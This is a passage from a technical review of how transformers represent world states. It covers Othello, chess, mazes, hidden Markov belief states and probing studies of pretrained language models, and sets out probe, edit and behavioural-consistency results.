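The unedited network scores 41.0%, so an edit at layer 7 barely changes the score. An edit at layer 0 does much worse than no edit, probably because single-layer edits have to be large and this one disrupts the computation in every later layer.

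### The skill of the players

In human games, unlike random Othello games, the players' skill is a hidden variable along with the board. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it also estimates skill.

Karvonen obtained a direction for skill without using the probe. He averaged the activations of the 8-layer or 16-layer network over 2,000 games between strong players, then subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players. He added this vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. A second set of games started with 20 random moves.

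| Network and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The table gives win rates, counting each draw as half a win. Drops in win rate are weak evidence about skill because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98% of the moves stayed legal. Increases are stronger evidence because an arbitrary change is unlikely to improve play.

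The largest gains come after random moves. Karvonen suggests this is because the network is trained to predict the next move, not to win. Twenty random moves look like weak play, so it predicts more weak play. His skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which fits this account. If the explanation is right, adding the skill vector corrects the network's mistaken estimate of the players' skill and lets it use ability it already has.

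The players' skill is easiest to read at the last layer, and the board somewhat earlier. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and some possible moves in parallel with the players' skill, which then influences the choice of move at the end. He didn't trace the components that would do this, and he couldn't explain why skill probes on the random networks improve with depth.

### Attention heads in a chess model

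In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar looked more closely at how a chess network gathers its information. They studied a 12-layer model by Toshniwal and colleagues, whose paper *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) argues for using chess to test whether a network tracks the state of the world. The model reads each move as two tokens, one for the square a piece leaves and one for the square it reaches. A researcher can therefore test the model's knowledge of the board without a probe, by supplying the first square and seeing where the model would move the piece standing there.

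Davis and Sukthankar averaged the attention patterns of all 144 heads over the first ten moves of 1,000 games. They found 20 heads that attend to the moves of one player, either the player to move or the opponent. OthelloGPT has heads of the same kind. Other heads in the chess model attend only to the squares that pieces left, or only to the squares they reached. Most of the regular patterns are in the first seven layers.

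Applying the final matrix at each layer shows that the output is already close to its final form after nine of the 12 layers, with a median cosine similarity of 0.92, though the top-ranked move often settles only in the last three layers. The study deliberately leaves out the board, so it shows which moves the heads read but not whether they use those moves to build a board. Averages over many games can also hide attention that depends on the position.

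### Mazes: a state already in the input

Solving a maze is a different problem because the input contains the whole layout, which never changes. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave their networks each maze as a list of open connections between neighbouring cells, in random order, followed by the start and target. The network has to write out the shortest path one cell at a time. It needs no rules to work out the layout, but it does have to combine the scattered connections into a route.

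Their best network has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters. On 6 × 6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths avoided the walls. On 7 × 7 mazes, denser than those it had trained on, it still reached the target 98.4% of the time, but the share of paths that avoided the walls fell to 29.7%.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained four linear probes for each cell, one for each side, to predict whether that side has a wall. The probes read only the activation at the token that marks the beginning of the path. In the networks with the clearest representations, they were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy was usually highest at layer 2. Some of these predictions are easy because the outer walls are always present. In a 6 × 6 maze with no loops and no unreachable cells, guessing a wall on every outer side and an opening everywhere else is right about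 65% of the time.

In the best network, probes became able to read the maze layout in the same periods of training when performance improved most. Some other networks solved mazes well even though the probes couldn't read the layout from them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the timing suggestive but incomplete evidence that the representation matters, and they didn't edit the representation to test this.

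They also looked for components that follow the path. In a smaller network, they used direct attribution to find heads that raise the score of the correct next cell. One of these, head 3 in layer 5, attends mainly to cells one open step from the current position, so they called it an adjacency head. The published version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), describes the evidence for such heads as preliminary.

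### How a maze network builds its connections

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) traces where the representation of a connection comes from. It studies two 6-layer networks of about 19 million parameters, Stan and Terry. Stan has a learned vector for each position in the sequence, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which build the distance between tokens into the attention calculation. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

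Each connection in the input consists of four tokens: a cell, a connecting sign, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The two cells are one and three tokens before the semicolon. Three of the eight heads in Stan's layer 0, and all four in Terry's, attend to exactly those positions. These heads copy information about both cells to the semicolon, so later layers can read the connection from a single token.

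If the maze is coloured like a chessboard, Stan's head 3 reads mainly cells of one colour and head 7 reads mainly cells of the other. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so each connection has one cell for each of these heads. Head 5 splits its attention and sometimes takes over head 7's role. The division is less tidy in long inputs. After position 100, the heads attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection.

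Spies and colleagues then checked this account without starting from the heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 0 and used decision trees to find which of its features predict a given connection at its semicolon. Terry represents each connection with one feature, while Stan uses two, one for the particular connection and one that is active for connections in general. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions left the networks' behaviour almost unchanged, so the features retain the information that later layers use.

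For Stan, the vectors that the heads write closely match the autoencoder's features, once the general feature is included. Spies and colleagues chose that feature's weight to give the best match, which makes close agreement easier to reach. In a second test that avoids this problem, they replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples that lack the connection, and measured the effect on the connection's feature. The features for particular cells responded to the heads that read those cells. Terry's heads also affect its features, but Spies and colleagues could not find a clear division of labour among them.

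### Adding and removing a connection

Spies and colleagues used these features to change the maze that the network encodes. At every semicolon, they set a connection's feature to the highest value seen in a small dataset to switch the connection on, or to zero to switch it off. They then checked whether the path changed to suit the altered maze, using 200 examples per connection.

Adding connections worked better than removing them, but the comparison is meaningful only for Terry. Every removal failed in Stan because a removal test starts with an input that contains the extra connection, which makes it longer than any input Stan was trained on. Stan can't solve these mazes even without an edit.

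Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Another possible reason is that the two cells are still next to each other in the input list after a feature is switched off, and later layers may read the connection from there. When a connection is added, nothing in the list contradicts it, because the list never states that a wall is present. Othello has the same problem, since heads in later layers can recover the original board from unedited positions.

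Stan fails when an extra connection in the text makes the input longer than those it was trained on. Unexpectedly, switching on the same connection inside the model changed its path correctly in 35% of cases. The failure therefore comes at least partly from how Stan processes longer inputs, and the layers that find a path can sometimes handle more connections than they received in training.

Earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes had failed. Spies and colleagues think Stan's pair of features explains this, since a probe's single direction would also disturb the general feature. They conclude that autoencoders are better suited than probes to finding a world model. In Othello, however, probes found far more of the board than autoencoders did, so neither method is better in general. Maze connections may be easier for an autoencoder to find because they are sparse. Each semicolon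 follows only one connection, whereas every Othello position includes the state of all 64 squares.

### When the state is a probability

In a hidden Markov process, a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens usually can't tell which state the system is in. At best, the observer can hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and update it after every token.

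Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether transformers trained on such tokens encode these beliefs. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the new token. Each entry of the matrix Tₓ is the probability that a system in one state moves to another and emits x. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

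The main example, a process called Mess3, has three states and three tokens. At each step the system stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Suppose the observer starts with no information and sees A, the token of state 1. The observer's belief about the current state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The next token is B.

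| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After allowing for a move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The observer now favours state 2 but still gives state 1 a substantial probability. If the tokens had come in the order B, A, the first two probabilities would be swapped.

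Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Plotting the belief for every possible sequence of tokens gives an intricate fractal pattern in that triangle. Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 4-layer transformer of width 64. They fitted a linear map from the activation a to the correct belief b:

b ≈ Wa + c

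W is a matrix and c is a constant vector, both fitted by least squares. Together they form a linear probe that predicts probabilities instead of labels. Applied to activations from the last layer, the probe reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A map from 64 dimensions to a triangle might produce a pattern that isn't in the activations, so Shai and colleagues tested for this. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

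In Mess3, different beliefs also give different predictions for the next token, so a network could encode the fractal just by encoding its predictions. A second process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about this process, but many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. If the network encodes beliefs, the distances between its representations should match the distances between beliefs even where the predictions agree. The distances between representations matched those between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for those between predictions.

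In this second network, Shai and colleagues could recover all the beliefs only by joining the activations of every layer, not from any single layer. They expected the last layer to lose some distinctions, because it can predict the next bit without separating beliefs that give the same prediction. But joining the layers also gives the linear map several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier. They note that another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves this task without a linear code for beliefs, so the task does not require the linear code found in trained networks.

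The theory of Shai and colleagues also covers board games. They observe that when the tokens fully determine the state, each belief is a certainty and corresponds to a board. Giving every possible board its own dimension would take far more dimensions than any network has. OthelloGPT avoids this by representing each square separately, with two directions per square.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

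Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs are present in the network but did not test how it computes them. Bayes' rule updates beliefs sequentially, but a transformer has only a few layers in which to do so. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what a single attention layer can do instead.

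A head adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and each contribution depends only on its own token. The best such a sum can reasonably do is treat every token as if it were the only evidence:

belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π]

where π is the belief before any token arrives. The bracket is the correction that token s would justify alone. In Mess3, a correction keeps its direction as it ages and shrinks by the same factor at every step, ζ = 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to one particular other state.

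One of their settings has x = 0.15, so ζ is 0.55, and each state emits its own token with probability 0.6. The table shows the calculation for the tokens A and B again.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for A, one step old | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Correction for B | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Sum | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
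| Exact belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The sum only approximates the exact belief, because attention adds evidence while Bayes' rule multiplies it. The error can be large when tokens are more reliable. With the probabilities that Shai and colleagues used, the same calculation gives state 3 a probability of −0.14.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers and found nearly this calculation. The attention weights shrink by a factor of about ζ with each step back and hardly depend on which token is there. The vectors that the head copies form three clusters, one per token, which point to the corners of a triangle. The weighted sums of these vectors form a fractal that differs from the exact one, as the formula predicts. The MLP then transforms it into the pattern of exact beliefs.

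The formula matches the network closely when each state emits its own token with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually worsens outside that range. The theory also predicts the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. They describe what the MLP achieves but do not explain how.

The formula also predicts that one attention head isn't enough when x is greater than 1/3. In that case, each of the other two states is more likely to come next than the current one, and ζ is negative. A token should then count for its state at one step and against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this alternation. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head encode the beliefs poorly in this case. With two heads, one handles even distances and the other odd distances, and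 they write vectors in opposite directions.

This may help explain why some heads in OthelloGPT read only one player's moves. Relative labels alternate in the same way with each turn, so a single head with fixed vectors and positive weights can't carry them forward from all earlier positions, but separate heads for each player's moves can.

### What recurs and what varies

The table compares what researchers have established in each domain. The Othello row combines results from several studies.

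| Domain | Reading the state | Editing it | Mechanism traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 99.6% of squares | Errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 | Parts of both stages |
| Chess | 99.6% of squares | Legal moves rise from 41% to 92% | Which moves some heads read |
| Mazes | Over 90% of walls | Adding a connection works better than removing one | How layer 0 assembles connections |
| Hidden Markov processes | Mean squared error of about 0.0004 | Not tested | The attention step, but not the MLP |

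A linear map can recover the state in all four domains, even when the state is a set of probabilities. In Othello, Mess3 and mazes, early attention heads select tokens largely by their position in the sequence, and the vectors they copy carry the content. The attention patterns in chess suggest the same. Attention is therefore easier to trace than the MLP layers, which are not fully explained in any of the domains.

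The variables these models represent differ more than the methods used to study them. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes an 8-layer transformer trained on the steps of solved Sudoku puzzles. The transformer represents the grid in terms of the rows, columns and boxes to which the rules of Sudoku apply, rather than cell by cell, much as OthelloGPT's labels depend on which player is to move. A researcher who probed only for the digit in each cell could miss this structure. Even two networks for the same task can differ. Stan and Terry, for example, differ in whether they use one feature or two for each connection.

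The evidence is also uneven, which limits comparison. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention step almost completely from theory, but neither they nor Shai and colleagues edited a belief to see whether the model's predictions changed to match. Karvonen successfully edited the chess board encoded in the network but did not trace how the network computes it. Othello and mazes are the only cases where researchers have both changed the encoded state and identified components that write it, and nobody has yet traced how the maze network turns the connections into a path.

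## Behavioural tests: does the model act as if it had one consistent board?

Behavioural tests compare a network's outputs across many move sequences, without looking at its activations. They check whether two move orders that lead to the same board produce the same predictions, and whether that agreement lasts for the rest of the game. Probes and edits can't establish this because they examine the network at one position in one game. They show that OthelloGPT encodes nearly the right board after a given list of moves, and that its next prediction depends on that board. But a network could encode the board well in ordinary games and still make predictions that depend on the order of the moves.

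Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed two such tests for any domain with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They say a network allows a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above 1%.

### Same board, same continuations

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. In Othello, the moves C5, C6, D6 and the moves D6, C6, C5 both leave White with discs on C6 and E4, and Black with discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5. White's only legal moves are then C4 and E6. A network fails if it allows E6 after one order but not the other, or if its predictions for the two orders differ at any later move.

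The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. After Black opens with C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. If Black opens with D6 instead, the board is different but White has the same three replies, so we have to look two moves ahead to test whether a network distinguishes the two boards. After White replies with C6, Black can play C7 if the opening was C5 but not if it was D6.

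The boundary between two states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first and illegal from the second. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network allows after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that actually separates the states. In the compression test the true boundary is empty, so a pair scores 1 if no sampled continuation separates the two sequences and 0 if any does.

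Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to show why next-move accuracy isn't enough. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a column is legal until it is full. A network that always gave every column the same probability would pick a legal one in over 99% of states, but it would encode nothing about the board and its recall would be zero.

### Two Othello networks

They applied the tests to Li and colleagues' two networks.

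| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| OthelloGPT (random games) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

OthelloGPT's compression score is more impressive than it looks because the test is strict. The test samples 30 continuations per pair, each running to the end of the game, and a single disagreement fails the pair. With about 50 moves left, each pair is tested on about 1,500 moves. If disagreements occurred independently on one move in 1,000, only 22% of pairs would pass. So even if OthelloGPT relies on a collection of local heuristics, together they produce very consistent predictions. This agrees with the edits, which suggested that its rules for legal moves use the same board.

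The test used only boards that at least two of 1,000 simulated random games reached. Random games diverge quickly, so most of these boards probably come from early in the game. The result is weaker evidence that the model also makes the same predictions when long, different move sequences lead to the same late position.

In another test, the networks played whole games while the researchers sometimes replaced the chosen move with a different legal one, either picked at random or ranked lowest by the network. The table gives the percentage of games with no illegal move.

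| Moves replaced | Championship, random | Championship, lowest-ranked | OthelloGPT, random | OthelloGPT, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

If a game lasts 60 moves, about 55% of games have no replaced move at the 1% rate. The championship network therefore made an illegal move in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the games with at least one replaced move.

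### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues found a similar split in three networks that predict turn-by-turn directions between two intersections in Manhattan. The first was trained on 2.9 million shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, the second on 31 million paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third on 91 million random walks.

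| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe can recover the current intersection from all three networks, yet a network often allows different continuations after two routes to the same place. The random-walk network scores 1.00 on compression when the test covers only the next turn, and 0.50 when it covers longer continuations. The scores also depend on the probability threshold. At a threshold of one in 10,000, this network scores fairly well on both compression (0.79) and distinction recall (0.97). At one in a million, compression rises to 0.99 but distinction recall falls to 0.11.

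Forced detours exposed the same weakness. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Its test routes average about 40 turns, so around a third would contain a detour, and nearly all of those must have failed. The random-walk network still completed 93% of routes with half the turns replaced.

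The errors also don't look random. The researchers drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets with physically impossible directions. A map drawn from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

### Why the championship network fails

Li and colleagues' results already showed a difference between the two Othello networks. Their best two-layer probe misread 9.4% of squares in the championship network, or about six per board, compared with 1.7% in OthelloGPT. Six wrong squares can easily change which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues nonetheless write that earlier tests rated the two networks similarly, and *From States to Dynamics* cites the championship network as evidence that legal moves and board decoding can both be near-perfect without consistent behaviour. The internal and behavioural evidence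 therefore conflict less than these accounts suggest, although a compression score of zero is still surprising for a network from which so much of the board can be read.

The 1% threshold may be part of the explanation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) criticises it as arbitrary. The paper also points out that training on strong players' games doesn't teach a network to separate illegal moves from bad ones, since both are rare. A bad but legal move could have a probability just above 1% after one move order and just below it after another, even if the network encodes the same board both times. This is less likely with OthelloGPT, because each legal move should have a probability well above 1% and each illegal move almost none. The threshold can't explain everything, though, because the championship network also fails the replacement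 test, which doesn't use it.

The championship network also trained on far fewer games than OthelloGPT, and its games covered a narrower range of positions. The Manhattan results suggest that range matters more than quantity. The network trained on varied shortest paths was larger and saw ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest paths, but it did little better, while training on random walks helped a great deal. But there were three times as many random walks as varied paths, so this comparison doesn't fully separate range from quantity.

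Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on chess games that were either random or played by people or chess engines. An adversary then played White against each network, always choosing the legal move that maximised the probability the network gave to any single illegal reply. Each game started from one of 1,000 openings in the network's training data.

When the networks were trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of matches against the one trained on 10 million random games and in about 38% against the one trained on 16 million human games. This is the reverse of the Othello result, but the human-game network did well only in positions like those in its training games. When matches started with 60 random moves, the adversary succeeded against it 86% of the time.

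The amount of training data also mattered. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, a network trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of matches, while one trained on 10 million did so in 67%. Some failures were related to game length instead, as many of the networks became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Othello games can't run past 60 moves, so this problem doesn't arise for OthelloGPT. Training Othello networks on equal numbers of random and championship games would more clearly separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of their range.

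Balogh and Jelasity also question whether chess networks use the board that probes find. They tested an adversary that chose moves to make a linear probe decode the board incorrectly, and it was much weaker than the adversary that tried to elicit illegal moves. When it elicited an illegal move from the networks with the largest training sets, that move was legal on the probe's version of the board in at most 19% of cases. The networks therefore usually made these illegal moves even though the decoded board was accurate enough to rule them out.

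However, their probes read only the last layer, where the network has already turned its information into a prediction. Edits that late also fail in OthelloGPT, although earlier ones work. Karvonen's edits to a chess network worked best in the middle layers. A network with a correct board can also make an illegal move if the rules it uses to turn the board into moves are faulty. The results are good evidence against a strong link at the last layer, but they don't contradict the successful edits at earlier layers.

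### What carries over to a new task

A network could also predict moves consistently without relying on the board when it learns a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a network, which means training it further on a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

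If the network generalises from the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different boards should agree only by chance. The first two rows of the table score these properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The other rows give accuracy on three tasks that depend on counting discs. "Trained" means a 12-layer transformer first learned to predict moves from 20 million Othello games.

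| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board holds more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves did not raise the first score and lowered the second. In four other architectures, it raised the first score but again lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't generalise from the board itself. They suggest that the networks group boards with the same legal moves, such as the two that follow the openings C5 and D6. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't.

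The random labels make this a hard test for a network that stores the board as separate squares. Such a network has similar activations for two boards that differ by one disc, so after training on only 100 labels it will tend to give them the same answer. Even a perfect linear encoding of the board could therefore score well below 1 on the second measure. Boards with the same legal moves also tend to resemble each other, which could explain some of the gap between 0.46 and 0.63. The disc-counting tasks suit a linear encoding much better, and the earlier training clearly helped on them.

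The test also covers only 210 ten-move openings, all with the same moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose them so that a network couldn't do well just by checking which squares the players had used. The results suggest that the trained network has useful information about the board but doesn't treat each complete board as a separate unit when it learns a new task. This is compatible with OthelloGPT's high compression score, which concerns only the task it was trained on.

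In the same paper's best-known result, a transformer predicted simulated orbits almost perfectly, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its answers followed a different meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that this failure depended on how the network received its data. The original design represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 tokens, whose starting vectors were unrelated, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned vectors with an R² of only 0.86.

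Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. With a long context, their networks fitted ellipses to the orbits. When the researchers limited attention to the most recent positions, the networks represented forces. Their reply covers only orbits. Its point about tokens is unlikely to explain the Othello result, since 20 million games give a network ample data on 60 squares.

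### Illegal moves inside OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT's behaviour is consistent but not perfect. *From States to Dynamics* divides illegal moves into moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square without capturing anything, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. Of 1,000 games sampled from the network's predicted probabilities, 885 had no illegal moves, an error rate of about 0.2% per move.

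The paper also reports a 7.1% probability of an illegal move at move 58. The main text describes this as the chance that move 58 itself is illegal, but the appendix defines it as the cumulative probability over the game so far. The cumulative reading fits the sampled games much better, because if the per-move risk rose steadily to 7%, most of them would contain an illegal move. A cumulative probability rises even when the error rate is constant, so the increase isn't evidence that OthelloGPT becomes less reliable late in the game.

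The researchers inserted illegal moves into legal games to study how the network responds to them. A linear probe on the activation after layer 5 at the inserted move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe sorted moves into legal ones and the three illegal classes with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. It did worst on moves onto occupied squares.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation z travels from one move to the next:

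dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that point in legal games, then compares the steps around a suspect move with those just before it. It treats unusually short steps as a sign of an illegal move. On raw activations, its AUROC was about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and at the threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 37% of legal moves. Measuring the steps between sparse autoencoder features instead raised the AUROC to 0.75 for the best of eight autoencoders.

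The detector uses the next few moves as well as the suspect one, so it can't warn of an illegal move before it happens. The researchers inserted the illegal moves, so the results show how OthelloGPT reacts to a broken rule, not what happens before it breaks one itself. The researchers leave causal tests to later work. One such test would be to push the activations towards a particular kind of violation and check whether OthelloGPT then makes that kind of illegal move.

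## Pretrained language models: how far the method carries

In Othello, researchers know all 64 squares of the hidden state and can compute the legal moves for any edited board. Neither is true of a language model trained on general text, where a probe measures only one property of the state. If an edit moves Tokyo to the longitude of Paris, no rule determines what the model should then write about Tokyo's time zone, food or neighbours. The same network also handles many unrelated tasks, and a direction found in one may mean something else in another. Researchers have made the most progress on narrow tasks where they write the text themselves and therefore know the state.

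### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of real-world locations and dates in Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through the models, then fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token of each name or headline. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better, raising the largest model's R² for places worldwide from 0.911 to 0.926. Garg later compared such scores with what can be predicted from the input text alone.

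A probe could also score well on a model that encodes countries but no coordinates. It could assign each country's direction the latitude and longitude of the country's centre, and the map would then be in the probe, not the model. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for left-out countries, and from 0.262 to 0.433 for left-out boroughs of New York City. The probes put left-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because features for regions that cross borders could give the same result.

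Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs that the model uses these directions by finding neurons whose weights align with them. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of the smallest model correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. When they fixed this activation at different values, the model predicted different decades for a song, a film and a book. They used nine other neurons as a comparison. The experiment resembles the edits made to Othello models, but it covers only three prompts.

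Gurnee and Tegmark also set four neurons to zero and listed the ten words that each change made hardest to predict. For one space neuron, many of these words were "Europe" in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in Europe". For one time neuron, most were parts of titles that came after mentions of singles from the early 1990s. A date might help to predict a title, but the connection is loose, and the lists don't show the average effect. They describe the neurons as strong evidence that the model uses the features, but only conjecture that the features belong to a larger causal model of the world.

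*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a later causal test by Chen and colleagues. They edited the activations for place names so that a probe would read coordinates closer to the true location or further from it. Making the coordinates more accurate barely improved the model's predictions, and Chen and colleagues attributed this to the model already performing near its best. They measured distance only from the true locations. A closer parallel to the Othello edits would move Tokyo to a chosen false location and check whether the model's answers fit it.

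*World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies published decoding tests to static word vectors, which are the same in every context. These vectors pass the controls that earlier studies used to rule out explanations based on vocabulary, including the use of texts that never name the property. Passing such a control therefore doesn't show that a model worked out the property from context.

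### States described in the prompt

The location of Tokyo is a stored fact, whereas a position in Othello is more like a situation that the prompt describes. Recent attempts to find representations of such situations in language models have had mixed results.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a three-dimensional subspace that encodes the relative positions of objects. Adding a vector from this subspace at the final token changed the model's answer as intended in 100 of 100 cases for the relation "above". But adding the vector at that token might only make the word "above" more likely, without changing the encoded position of any object.

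*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found a weaker encoding. Its best probes for spatial variables reached an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the model's answers, so the information has some effect. However, the encoding was fragile and differed between tasks.

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) shows how much of a probe's score can come from the input. It probed eight pretrained models for two properties of geometric constraints. On one property, the probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 (macro-F1, an average F1 over the classes), while probes on networks with random weights scored 0.676 to 0.690. Training raised the score more on the other property, by roughly 0.17 to 0.23, but a nonlinear predictor given the raw numbers from the problem did about as well as the probes. The pretrained models had put the information into a linear form,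 but this is little evidence of whether they use it to answer.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies pretrained models as they predict sequences from a hidden Markov process given in the prompt. Of the candidate representations compared, a "soft n-gram", a summary of the last few observations, had the strongest causal effect. A linear probe can also recover the correct belief about the hidden state, and edits to the probed subspace steer the output. By the standard used for Othello, these two results would suggest that the model predicts from beliefs. But beliefs and recent observations carry overlapping information, so an edit to one can partly change the other. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence when the researcher has tested only one candidate.

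### Looking back for a character's belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) followed a state described in the prompt through much of a model's computation. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question asks what one of them believes a container holds. Under rules stated in the prompt, the right answer is "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor watched the other fill it.

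Most of the experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model that answers about 95% of the questions correctly when neither character can see the other. Many smaller models failed too often to study. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, container and drink a label, called an ordering ID, based on its order of appearance in the story. The model then finds the answer by matching labels, which they call a lookback.

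In a lookback, the model stores a label at an earlier word, alongside information it may need later. It also stores a copy of the label at the token where it must answer. An attention head at that token attends to the earlier word with the matching label and copies the information stored there. The table shows these steps for the question of what Bob believes the bottle contains.

| Layers | Step | In the example |
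|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers carry ordering IDs | "Bob" and "bottle" are each first |
| 33–38 | The drink's token holds its own ID and those of its character and container | "beer" holds three firsts |
| By 34 | The IDs from the question reach the final token, and attention matches them to a drink | the final token matches "beer" |
| 34–52 | The final token holds the drink's ID | first drink |
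| 52–56 | A second lookback replaces the ID with the word | "beer" |

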